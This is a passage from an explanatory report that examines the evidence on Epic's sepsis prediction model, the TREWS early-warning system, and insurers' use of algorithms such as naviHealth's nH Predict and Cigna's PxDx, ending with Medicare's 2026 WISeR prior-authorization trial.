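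Patel and colleagues list the model's sensitivity in this study as 33% and its specificity as 83%. About 66 patients in 1,000 admissions to the Michigan hospital would have sepsis, and at those rates the model would flag 22 of them and miss 44. It would also flag 159 of the 934 patients without sepsis, so staff would get alerts about 181 patients, 12% of whom would have sepsis.

The benefit was smaller than the 22 correct alerts suggest, because doctors were already treating most of these patients. In the whole study, the model flagged only 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics promptly. That is about 5 per 1,000 admissions, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one whom the alert might have helped. The 183 were 7% of all the septic patients, though Jercich mistakenly describes them as 7% of the septic patients whom clinicians had missed.

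### Why Epic's figure was higher

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, blamed the way Epic had defined sepsis during development. Epic counted patients as having sepsis if hospitals had billed for it, but billing practices differ between hospitals and even between departments. Epic also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. If they missed a case and nobody billed for it, Epic would have counted that patient as healthy.

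The Michigan team defined sepsis by criteria closer to those of US federal health agencies, which require signs of organ dysfunction. Researchers who kept to billing codes got results closer to Epic's. Bennett and colleagues found an AUC of 0.73 at five Colorado hospitals. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a test by Cull and colleagues in which the model's AUC was 0.83. These hospitals also had different patients, so the definition may not explain the whole difference.

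The model's inputs included antibiotics, which doctors often order because they already suspect sepsis. At Michigan, among septic patients who got antibiotics, the median order came 55 minutes before they met the formal criteria for sepsis. If the score jumps when the order appears in the record, a standard evaluation counts this as a correct prediction nearly an hour ahead, although the doctor has learned nothing from it. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the inputs.

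Epic could have seen a warning sign in 2019, because one of its employees co-wrote the Colorado paper. In that study, the model was more accurate than the hospitals' existing warning score, which had an AUC of 0.62. But it reached the alert threshold a median of seven hours after staff first measured the patient's blood lactate, which doctors often test when they suspect sepsis. The delay may have been partly because the model did not run in the emergency departments.

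### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the Michigan researchers had tested a "hypothetical configuration" with a low threshold, without the tuning that hospitals do before launch. It argued that a low threshold suits a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses need a higher one. Hospitals do face this choice. CAP Today's *Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk* cites an Epic report in which 16% of alerts were correct at a threshold of 4% and 50% were correct at a threshold of 40%.

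A threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and Michigan's own hospital used it for alerts. Raising it would have reduced false alarms, but the model, which already missed two thirds of the septic patients, would have missed even more. The threshold also can't explain why the AUC fell from at least 0.76 to 0.63, because AUC does not depend on it.

Epic also said that doctors might otherwise have missed the 183 patients. This is a fair point, but nobody knows how many of them would have received earlier treatment, and staff would have spent time on the other alerts. Even if customers had "complete transparency" into the model, as the company also said, patients and most outside researchers did not.

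Singh conceded that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, and said the two sides differed over how to define the onset and timing of sepsis. He thought billing codes were too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. His description of the disagreement seems right, because Epic's figure may have been accurate under its own definition, but a hospital buying an early warning system would naturally have taken it to show how well the model warned of sepsis early.

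### Counting only the scores before treatment

If the model partly detects what doctors already suspect, it should do worse when evaluators ignore every score from after doctors began to act. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using 77,582 Michigan hospitalizations. They looked for the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, and compared three cut-off points:

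| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first of these orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Accuracy figures that include scores up to discharge have no practical value, since some of those scores come from after the patient had developed sepsis. The model did no better than guessing before doctors first ordered testing or treatment for sepsis. In 85% of septic hospitalizations, doctors had placed such an order before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, so even the AUC of 0.62 depended heavily on patients they were already testing or treating.

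Leakage explains only part of the drop. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, presumably because early records contain less information. The AUC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, so the comparison suggests that much of its decline came from the difficulty of the task. The method may also have slightly understated both models' performance. It used each patient's highest score, and patients without sepsis who never had one of these orders had their whole stay to reach a high score.

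An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the model in clinical use and published findings that it helped patients. At least one, the Cleveland hospital system MetroHealth, had good evidence. In its randomised study, emergency patients whose care teams could see the warnings got antibiotics sooner than patients with usual care and spent more days alive and out of hospital. An alert that arrives after a doctor suspects sepsis can still help if the doctor has not yet ordered antibiotics. MetroHealth also sent its alerts to pharmacists, so the benefit may have come as much from how staff used the model as from its accuracy.

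Other studies of its effects are weaker or less favourable. Burgin and colleagues, whom Kamran and colleagues cite, found that patients did not get antibiotics sooner. Cull and colleagues reported that the odds of death from sepsis fell by 44% after their hospital introduced alerts, but they compared two periods without randomisation. Dutta and colleagues warn that staff paying more attention to sepsis may have recorded more mild cases, which would lower the death rate without saving anyone.

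### Differences between hospitals

In a study of nine hospitals and more than 800,000 patient encounters, Lyons and colleagues found that the model's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, cancer patients and patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. These hospitals most need a warning system, but sepsis is harder to pick out there because very sick patients have abnormal readings for many reasons.

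Patel and colleagues pooled the published validations and got an AUC of 0.65, with a confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70, entirely below Epic's figure. This average draws on few sources, since nine of its 11 results come from the study by Lyons and colleagues and the other two from overlapping periods at Michigan. When Wong and colleagues ran the original model at four health systems, using another definition of sepsis and including emergency patients, they got AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84. Some hospitals could therefore have matched Epic's figure, but they would have had to test the model to know.

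A respectable AUC would not guarantee timely alerts. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim et al., 2024) covered 145,885 encounters. The median warning time was zero minutes, so about half of the alerts gave no advance warning. The model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window.

Staff who get many late or false alerts may stop reading them. At one major health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, according to the commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reports that some hospitals turned the alerts off.

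### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. Company documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* show that Epic responded to the main criticisms. It recommended training the model on each hospital's own data, adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and made the model rely less on antibiotic orders. Wong and colleagues report that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, but more than 100 organisations still had the old one.

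Wong and colleagues ran the old and new versions on the same patients at four health systems, across 227,091 encounters, and the new one performed better at every site. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, in line with or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. When they counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

False alarms remain common. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The new version also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who became septic before then. At Michigan, this removed 30% of the septic patients. Counting them as missed lowers the share of cases caught there from 60% to about 42%.

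Dutta and colleagues ran a silent trial at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, before deciding whether to use the model. They trained it on about 250,000 local encounters and tested it on 198,494 later ones. The AUC varied with the definition of sepsis, so a vendor could honestly quote any of three figures. It was 0.89 under Sepsis-3 (the research definition used in training), 0.94 under the definition used for US hospital quality reporting, and 0.85 under the one used for public health surveillance.

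The choice of patients mattered more, because about two thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. Few of those patients had sepsis, so the model could easily rank them low. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75. Part of the apparent progress since the Michigan study, which covered only hospitalized patients, therefore comes from testing on an easier mix of patients.

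Dutta and colleagues conclude that the new version did not perform significantly worse when they counted only scores from before clinicians recognised sepsis. That holds for scores from before antibiotics and blood cultures, but counting only scores from before the first lactate order lowered the AUC under the Sepsis-3 definition from 0.89 to 0.75. The new version depends much less on treatment than the old one, but it may still benefit from doctors' early suspicions.

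Under the Sepsis-3 definition used in these studies, a patient counted as septic only if doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics. The researchers therefore could not measure whether the model finds septic patients whom nobody treats, although those are the patients a hospital would most like it to find.

The definition may also place the onset of sepsis too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. At Mass General Brigham, the median warning came 3.4 hours before onset. A model can therefore warn before the official onset time and still be slower than a good doctor, although clinicians may be more decisive when reading a written case than on a busy ward.

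Wong and colleagues recommend that hospitals mute repeat alerts to spare staff. Tuttle and colleagues tested what muting would do at three Boston-area hospitals, using the new version of the model without local training. When they scored individual predictions, there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Muting alerts for eight hours after each alert lowered the AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because early false alerts silenced later ones that would have been correct. A hospital that plans to mute alerts should therefore test the model with muting on.

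### The Johns Hopkins system

TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, is a sepsis model from Johns Hopkins University that researchers studied prospectively in live use. Its developers trained it on five years of data from three hospitals and tried to account for other illnesses that can look like sepsis. After feedback from clinicians, they changed it to raise an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction, which reduces false alarms but delays some warnings.

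Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS raised 31,591 alerts in 469,419 encounters, or about 7%, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. The system's sensitivity was 82%. These numbers are far better than those for Epic's first version, but the studies differ in their patients and definitions. Seeing an alert may also make clinicians more likely to diagnose sepsis.

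*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes the main outcome study, by Adams and colleagues, which covered more than 590,000 encounters. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis* also reports that the system got antibiotics to patients 1.85 hours sooner.

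This is better evidence than an AUC, because it concerns what happened to patients. But all the patients in the mortality comparison had an alert, and nobody assigned them at random to a quick or slow response. Clinicians may have responded faster to clear-cut cases, or on well-staffed wards where patients would have done better anyway. The researchers could adjust for differences that appeared in the records, but not for everything that made a doctor respond late. The comparison also cannot separate the value of the alert from the value of prompt treatment, which doctors already knew to be important. To measure what TREWS adds, researchers would need to randomise patients, wards or hospitals to have the system or not.

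Simpler alerts might do as well as TREWS. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies of sepsis alerts and found a 19% lower risk of death with them, about the same as the 18.2% relative reduction reported for TREWS, although the comparison groups differ. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* attributes much of TREWS's success to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped design it, but notes that TREWS differs from Epic's model in too many ways to isolate one cause.

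In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared a sepsis device from Bayesian Health. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) records the decision as "substantially equivalent", meaning the agency found the device comparable to one already legally on the market. That finding does not show that the device saves lives. Company officials call it the first cleared AI device to detect sepsis before clinicians suspect it, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. A hospital could test whether the device detects sepsis that early in its own patients by counting only the alerts that come before a doctor's first order, as Kamran and colleagues did with Epic's model.

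## nH Predict and automated review of insurance claims

A hospital that uses Epic's sepsis model can check the alerts against its patients' records, but patients have no such way to check the software their health insurer uses. They learn only that the insurer will not pay. Most of the public evidence about the software comes from lawsuits, documents that investigators obtained, and statistics on appeals.

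The best-known case concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. It belongs to naviHealth, a UnitedHealth Group subsidiary that reviews care for Medicare Advantage plans. These plans are private alternatives to Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for older people. They enrol more than half of all Medicare beneficiaries, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026).

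The government pays these insurers a fixed amount per member, so they generally gain when members use less care. A stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation, cost Medicare $16,000 on average in 2023. Nearly all Medicare Advantage members need prior authorization for such a stay, which means the insurer must approve it before paying. These reviews can prevent needed care as well as unnecessary care.

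### How naviHealth reviews a nursing-facility stay

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account of the review process. Before admission, a naviHealth care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, reviews the request. The coordinator can approve it but cannot deny it. If the coordinator cannot tell whether the stay is medically necessary, a medical director, who is a physician, decides.

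Once the patient is in the facility, naviHealth reviews whether the stay should continue. At this stage, nH Predict compares the patient with past patients and estimates the length of the stay, the likely recovery of function, the intensity of therapy, the help the patient will need afterwards and the risk of a return to hospital. Its report also shows where similar patients went when they left. The coordinator uses the report to plan the discharge and help choose dates for reviewing the stay.

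On a review date, the coordinator collects the facility's records and either extends coverage or refers the case to a medical director. The director applies Medicare's criteria, which include needing daily skilled care that, in practice, only such a facility can provide. If the director decides the patient no longer qualifies, the patient gets a notice that coverage is ending and can appeal. About 1,500 coordinators work on these continuing stays and another 460 on prior authorization. NaviHealth has about 122 medical directors.

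Senate investigators obtained one of the tool's reports, for a patient who entered a nursing facility on 3 June 2019. The tool estimated that the patient would need 16.6 days of care, based on "similar patients". According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth denied further coverage on the 17th day. UnitedHealth says its own plans did not use the tool until July 2019, so this patient probably had another insurer. The timing suggests that the estimate led to the denial but doesn't prove it, because an accurate estimate would also fall close to the day the patient was ready to leave.

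How long similar patients stayed is also a poor guide to how long a particular patient needs to stay. Past stays depended partly on what insurers were willing to cover, and many patients will need longer than the typical patient. If staff steered patients towards the predicted discharge date, the predictions would come true, as they did for the imaginary hospital that withheld radiotherapy. Comparing predicted with actual stays would then not reveal the problem.

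### What the two sides dispute

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke a leg and an ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth Group's insurance business, covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. This account comes from *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), a newsletter piece critical of the industry. In November 2023, Lokken's estate and others sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota.

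*UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*, by the law firm AGG, quotes the plaintiffs' allegation that the company used AI "in place of real medical professionals". Potter also cites internal naviHealth documents that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. Ross and Herman first reported on these documents in a series for STAT. They wrote that such predictions had become so central to Medicare Advantage that insurers were buying the companies that made them.

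UnitedHealth replies that only physicians deny care on medical grounds, and that they judge each case individually without relying on nH Predict. It also says that coordinators have not used the tool for any part of prior authorization since May 2023, and that naviHealth does not use it at all for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term acute care hospitals, which treat sicker patients.

The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. The company itself says the estimate helps determine when a coordinator asks whether a stay should end. If the tool's estimates were all three days too short, coordinators would tend to review patients earlier and might refer more borderline cases, and the medical directors might deny more of them. A physician would still make every denial, possibly without having seen the estimate. A target tied to the projected days would strengthen this effect by giving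 coordinators a reason to refer patients who were about to exceed the projection.

### What the court will and will not decide

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. The two that survived are for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. Both rest on UnitedHealthcare's insurance documents, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide insurance claims. The court will therefore ask whether the company kept that promise, and does not have to decide whether Lokken needed more care or whether nH Predict's estimates were accurate.

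The plaintiffs' main theory of damages is that members overpaid for their insurance. In the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), they argue that members would not have paid as much had they known how the company used the tool. On that theory, a member could apparently win damages without proving that any particular denial was medically wrong.

UnitedHealth wanted the court to settle first whether the tool had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' own cases, and to leave wider disclosure for later. The court refused. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March then settled what the company must hand over. The list includes:

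- documents that discuss or analyse nH Predict, including its goals, its expected benefits and whether its designers meant it to supplant physicians' decisions;
- policies and staff training on nursing-facility claims since January 2017, more than two years before UnitedHealthcare's plans started using the tool;
- the savings that UnitedHealth projected in post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) when it bought naviHealth;
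- records of pay, performance and discipline for coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about post-acute care;
- the internal AI Review Board's work on the tool, and the names of its members.

The company does not have to produce the tool's source code, data, rules or underlying medical guidelines, because the court did not think them relevant to a contract claim. It also does not have to produce documents on whether its practices met generally accepted medical standards. These limits make sense for a case about who made the decisions, but they prevent the plaintiffs from running the tool on past patients to measure its errors. The plaintiffs may still find internal tests among the documents that analyse the tool.

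No court has ruled on the merits, and the parties are still gathering evidence. In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of all affected members (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). It also set December 2027 as the date by which the case should be ready for trial. Georgetown Law's docket lists four more scheduling orders in August and September, so these dates may have moved.

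In August UnitedHealth also asked to add a defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which can bar customers from suing over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected that the request came more than a year after the deadline. UnitedHealth filed an amended answer on 4 September.

### What the Senate investigation found

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9% of prior authorization requests for post-acute care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its denial rate for all types of care hardly changed, from 7.3% in 2019 to 7.6% in 2022. Insurers had to report only the overall rate, so regulators could not have seen the rise in post-acute denials.

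The report's appendix divides UnitedHealthcare's denial rates by type of facility:

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Rehabilitation hospitals | 43.6% | 41.8% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Long-term acute care hospitals | 53.7% | 50.9% | 69.2% | 83.7% |

The ninefold rise for nursing facilities may be weaker evidence against nH Predict than it looks, because denials also rose steeply at the two kinds of hospital, where UnitedHealth says naviHealth does not use the tool. The numbers of requests in the appendix imply that these hospitals account for about 46% of the extra denials between 2020 and 2022. If UnitedHealth is right about where the tool is used, something else caused nearly half of the increase and may have affected nursing facilities too.

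A before-and-after comparison also needs a clear starting date. The Senate staff treat 2022 as naviHealth's first full year of managing UnitedHealthcare's post-acute care, while UnitedHealth says naviHealth began some of this work in July 2019. Humana's figures are another reason for caution, because it had used naviHealth since 2017 and its denial rate for nursing facilities fell from 7.1% in 2019 to 6.3% in 2022.

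Some internal documents concern software other than nH Predict. In early 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested an "auto authorization model", which sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed human review. According to the minutes of an internal committee, requests were handled faster in testing, but more were denied ("an increase in adverse determination rate"). The minutes attribute the increase to evidence against approval that the original reviewers had missed. The committee tentatively approved the model the following month.

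The Senate staff accurately present this as a company adopting a tool after learning that it increased denials. However, they add in a footnote that clinicians apparently still made the denials, but denied more often when they used the model. More denials could mean that the model found real problems or that it led reviewers to reject valid requests. UnitedHealthcare could have checked by giving the requests whose outcome changed to independent doctors who did not know either decision, much as the Bangkok hospital did with Watson's recommendations. The minutes describe the extra denials as "validated", but the Senate staff do not say who checked them or how.

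CVS's documents show more plainly what the company counted as an error. In 2019 it tested a model that predicted which requests for inpatient care it would approve, so that it could approve those automatically. It called an approval a "mistake" if its own staff thought the request should have been denied. CVS tried two settings on nearly half a million Medicare Advantage requests:

| | "Mistake" rate | Net financial result |
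|---|---|---|
| Maximise savings | 1.5% | about $3.6 million saved |
| Maximise automatic approvals | 2.1% | more than $400,000 lost |

At the setting that maximised savings, the "mistake" rate was 5.2% for post-acute care and 0.5% for acute hospital care. A later presentation suggested automatically approving 2.0% of post-acute requests, compared with 12.2% across the Medicare Advantage division.

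This measure treated the company's own judgment as correct, much as Watson's concordance rates treated doctors' choices. If a model would have approved a request that CVS had wrongly denied, the measure counted that as a mistake. An insurer has a legitimate interest in not paying for care that members do not need, but the measure covered only approvals, so it could not show how often members were wrongly refused care. CVS did not use these models for admission decisions during the years the report covers. It introduced one in May 2023, for skilled nursing facilities only.

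Another CVS presentation, from October 2022, shows the financial reasons for concentrating on approvals. Automatic approval of inpatient requests could save at most $13.3 million in administrative costs, while the company estimated that its denials had saved $2.5 billion in medical costs. Both figures cover all its lines of business.

None of these documents shows that an algorithm wrongly denied care. The staff found the figures troubling whether they resulted from predictive technology or human discretion, and Humana's records show how discretion can raise denials. Its denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose from 39.9% in 2020 to 61.4% in 2022, after training sessions that stressed the cost of these hospitals and taught staff how to explain denials. The investigators found no documents showing that predictive technology was behind this rise. The end of pandemic-era leniency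 may explain part of it.

### The "90% error rate"

The 90% error rate that news reports and social media posts often attribute to nH Predict is an overturn rate. According to Potter, the figure comes from the complaint, which alleges that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were overturned, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. It is therefore very little evidence of how many of the unappealed denials were wrong.

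At those percentages, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals, of which 18 would succeed and 2 would fail. Nobody would re-examine the other 9,980. If every successful appeal corrected a mistake and every failed appeal confirmed a correct decision, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

Patients who appeal are also unlikely to be typical. Those with strong cases have more reason to appeal, which would make the overturn rate higher than the share of all denials that are wrong. But some patients with equally strong cases may be too ill to appeal or may not know how. The appeals alone do not show which effect is larger.

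Measuring nH Predict's error rate would require comparing its estimates with how long patients needed to stay, as judged by doctors who had not seen the estimates. Even a perfect count of wrong denials would not measure the tool's accuracy, because a medical director may deny care for reasons unrelated to the estimate, and an estimate may be badly wrong without leading to a denial.

### The inspector general's figures

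Much better data on appeals became available in June 2026 from the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG). Its report, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. The data come from 19 insurers with about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026). The insurers denied 12% of requests. Patients or their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those appealed.

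Of every 1,000 denials, then, patients appealed 180. The insurers reversed 171 of those and upheld 9, and nobody tested the other 820. If all the reversed denials were wrong and all the upheld ones were right, between 171 (17.1%) and 991 (99.1%) of the 1,000 denials were wrong, depending on how many of the 820 were. If half of the 820 were wrong, the total would be 581 (58.1%).

An audit of a random sample avoids this problem because the auditors choose which denials to examine. According to the Senate report, the inspector general did this for prior authorization denials from 2019 and found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That audit covered many kinds of care, so the figure may not hold for nursing facilities. As an illustration, if 13% of the 820 untested denials were wrong, the total number of wrong denials would be about 278 of 1,000, or 28%. That error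 rate would be far below the 95% overturn rate but still serious.

Comparing types of facility shows how misleading an overturn rate can be. KFF gives the appeal and overturn rates for all three, and the numbers below apply them to 1,000 denials of each type:

| | Overturn rate | Reversed | Upheld | Never tested | Possible share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facilities | 95% | 171 | 9 | 820 | 17% to 99% |
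| Rehabilitation hospitals | 43% | 133 | 177 | 690 | 13% to 82% |
| Long-term acute care hospitals | 36% | 130 | 230 | 640 | 13% to 77% |

Insurers reversed 17% of all nursing facility denials and 13% of hospital denials. The overturn rate on appeal suggests a much larger difference in the quality of decisions, since it is more than twice as high for nursing facilities as for either kind of hospital. The share of all denials reversed differs less because patients denied a nursing facility appealed less often. The hospital figures come from a companion report, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, which also found that the three largest insurers denied these requests more often than most of their competitors.

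The lower bounds depend on the assumption that each reversal corrected a mistake. KFF points out that insurers may also reverse denials to protect a plan's star rating, a public quality score. If an insurer upholds its denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there lowers the rating. Insurers may therefore give in on appeals they could have won. A Humana training presentation in the Senate documents also linked lost appeals to star ratings. Late records may also explain some reversals, since UnitedHealthcare staff who discussed the company's high overturn rate wanted to collect more clinical information at the start.

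Star ratings cannot be the whole explanation, because insurers upheld most appealed denials for the two kinds of hospital. But those stays cost more, so insurers had more reason to contest them. The 95% overturn rate makes it hard to doubt the inspector general's conclusion that some patients were initially denied necessary care.

At UnitedHealthcare the rate was 99.7%, according to a 2026 letter to the company from two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Patients who appealed were almost certain to get the stay, so the outcome depended mainly on whether anyone appealed. Patients who won still lost time. KFF reports that an initial denial delayed post-acute care by five to six days on average.

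NaviHealth handled half of the nursing-facility requests in the inspector general's study. It denied 14%, compared with 11% when insurers reviewed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors, and insurers reversed 97% of its denials on appeal. These figures are a poor basis for judging nH Predict, because they concern admissions in June 2024, and UnitedHealth says naviHealth's coordinators had stopped using the tool at the admission stage more than a year earlier. The study also did not cover decisions to end stays that had already begun, which are the subject of the lawsuit.

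The figures offer a little indirect evidence that naviHealth's high denial rates do not depend on nH Predict. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for nursing-facility admissions was 12.6% in 2022 and 12.9% in June 2024. If coordinators did stop using the tool between those dates, its removal did not lower the rate. *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, from Becker's, reports that naviHealth also denied 68% of requests for rehabilitation hospitals and 73% for long-term acute care hospitals, higher rates than those of insurers or other contractors. UnitedHealth says the tool has no role in either kind of decision. Both comparisons rely on the company's own account of when and where it used the tool.

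An insurer can have a high denial rate without depriving patients of care they need. InsuranceNewsNet's *Report finds high denial rates at UnitedHealth, two other Medicare Advantage plans* quotes a critic of the inspector general's reports, who cites an earlier estimate from the same office that traditional Medicare paid rehabilitation hospitals $5.7 billion in 2013 for care that was not reasonable and necessary. The Senate report also mentions studies, mostly of data from 2018 or earlier, in which Medicare Advantage members used less post-acute care than other patients and did as well or better. These findings justify reviewing requests, but they do not show that the care insurers refuse is unnecessary.

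An insurer could also lower its overturn rate without treating patients better. In December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to identify cases likely to lead to an appeal. The group's stated aim was to make the correct decision early. But if a company approved only the requests whose denials would probably be overturned on appeal, its overturn rate would fall while patients unlikely to appeal fared no better. An audit of randomly chosen denials would be much harder to game.

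### Cigna's PxDx and nominal human review

The insurer Cigna is fighting a separate lawsuit over a system called PxDx. According to the complaint, which Potter cites, PxDx let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second. No doctor can read a patient's record in a second, so if the allegation is true, the software's rules determined the denials and the doctors only signed them.

Cigna has publicly described PxDx as a simple sorting tool that matches procedure codes with diagnosis codes and involves no AI. It has also said that the review does not deny anyone care because it takes place after treatment. That timing does distinguish PxDx from nH Predict, since a patient in a nursing facility may have to leave when coverage ends. But a refusal to pay after treatment can still leave the patient or doctor with the bill. The case was still under way in late September 2026.

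Even if PxDx is a simple tool, the doctors' review may not have been genuine. If Cigna does not cover a certain test for a certain diagnosis, a doctor may have little to add in most cases. The doctor is useful for catching exceptions, such as when a clinic has entered the wrong diagnosis code or a patient has an unusual condition. Cigna could test the review by mixing in planted claims that the rules wrongly reject and counting how many the doctors catch. Doctors who approve whole batches of denials would presumably catch none.

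The same test would be harder to apply at naviHealth because the software does not propose denials and its influence would be less direct. A better test would be to hide nH Predict's estimates from coordinators for a random half of patients. If the tool only helps with planning, denials should be about equally common in both groups. If patients whose coordinators saw the estimates lost coverage earlier, the tool would be affecting decisions, regardless of who signed them. NaviHealth could then compare how often patients in each group returned to hospital to see whether the shorter stays did any harm.

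Insurers have mostly answered concerns about automation by saying that a human makes every final denial, as all three companies in the Senate investigation did. At CVS, the reviewers who issued denials could see what the software had recommended, although the company said it did not direct them to look. Medicare's February 2024 guidance allows insurers to use AI to help predict the length of a stay, but requires them to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient. The Senate staff objected that the guidance does not explain how insurers should keep the prediction from influencing the decision.

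Whether human reviewers exercise real judgment also depends on what happens to staff who disagree with the software. A coordinator who risks discipline for exceeding the projected days has less freedom than the job description suggests. Similar pressure can arise when vendors earn a share of the savings, as in Medicare's 2026 trial of AI prior authorization. The pay and disciplinary records that UnitedHealth must now produce should show how much freedom naviHealth's coordinators had.

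## Medicare's 2026 trial of AI prior authorization

Until 2026, doctors rarely needed approval before treating patients in traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself. In 2023, prior authorization applied to less than 1% of spending in Part B, which pays for doctors' services and outpatient care, according to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*.

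In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began a six-year trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). It chose one technology company for each of six states (Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington) and encouraged the companies to use AI. Senator Maria Cantwell's *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*, a critical report from April 2026, lists the 13 services covered, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, surgery to fuse bones in the neck, and skin substitutes for wounds that do not heal.

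### How a request moves through the system

Doctors in these states have three options, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. They can send an authorization request to the vendor, send it to the regional contractor that pays Medicare's claims, which forwards it, or treat the patient without requesting authorization. If they don't request authorization, the vendor reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

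Medicare will generally pay if the vendor approves a request. If the vendor denies it, the doctor can resubmit it any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician. A formal appeal is harder to get, because people can appeal only a denied claim, not a denied request. The doctor must first give the patient notice that Medicare may not pay, provide the treatment without approval, and then submit a claim that Medicare denies.

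Software can approve a request by itself, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every denial.

### What CMS promised and how it chose the vendors

In its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, CMS promised decisions within 72 hours on requests sent through a vendor's website, and within two days on urgent ones. It aimed for automatic approval wherever possible and said the programme would make reviews faster, more accurate and more consistent, but it set a numerical target only for speed. CMS said it would audit the vendors' accuracy and might expel those that were often wrong, but it did not say how many wrong denials it would allow.

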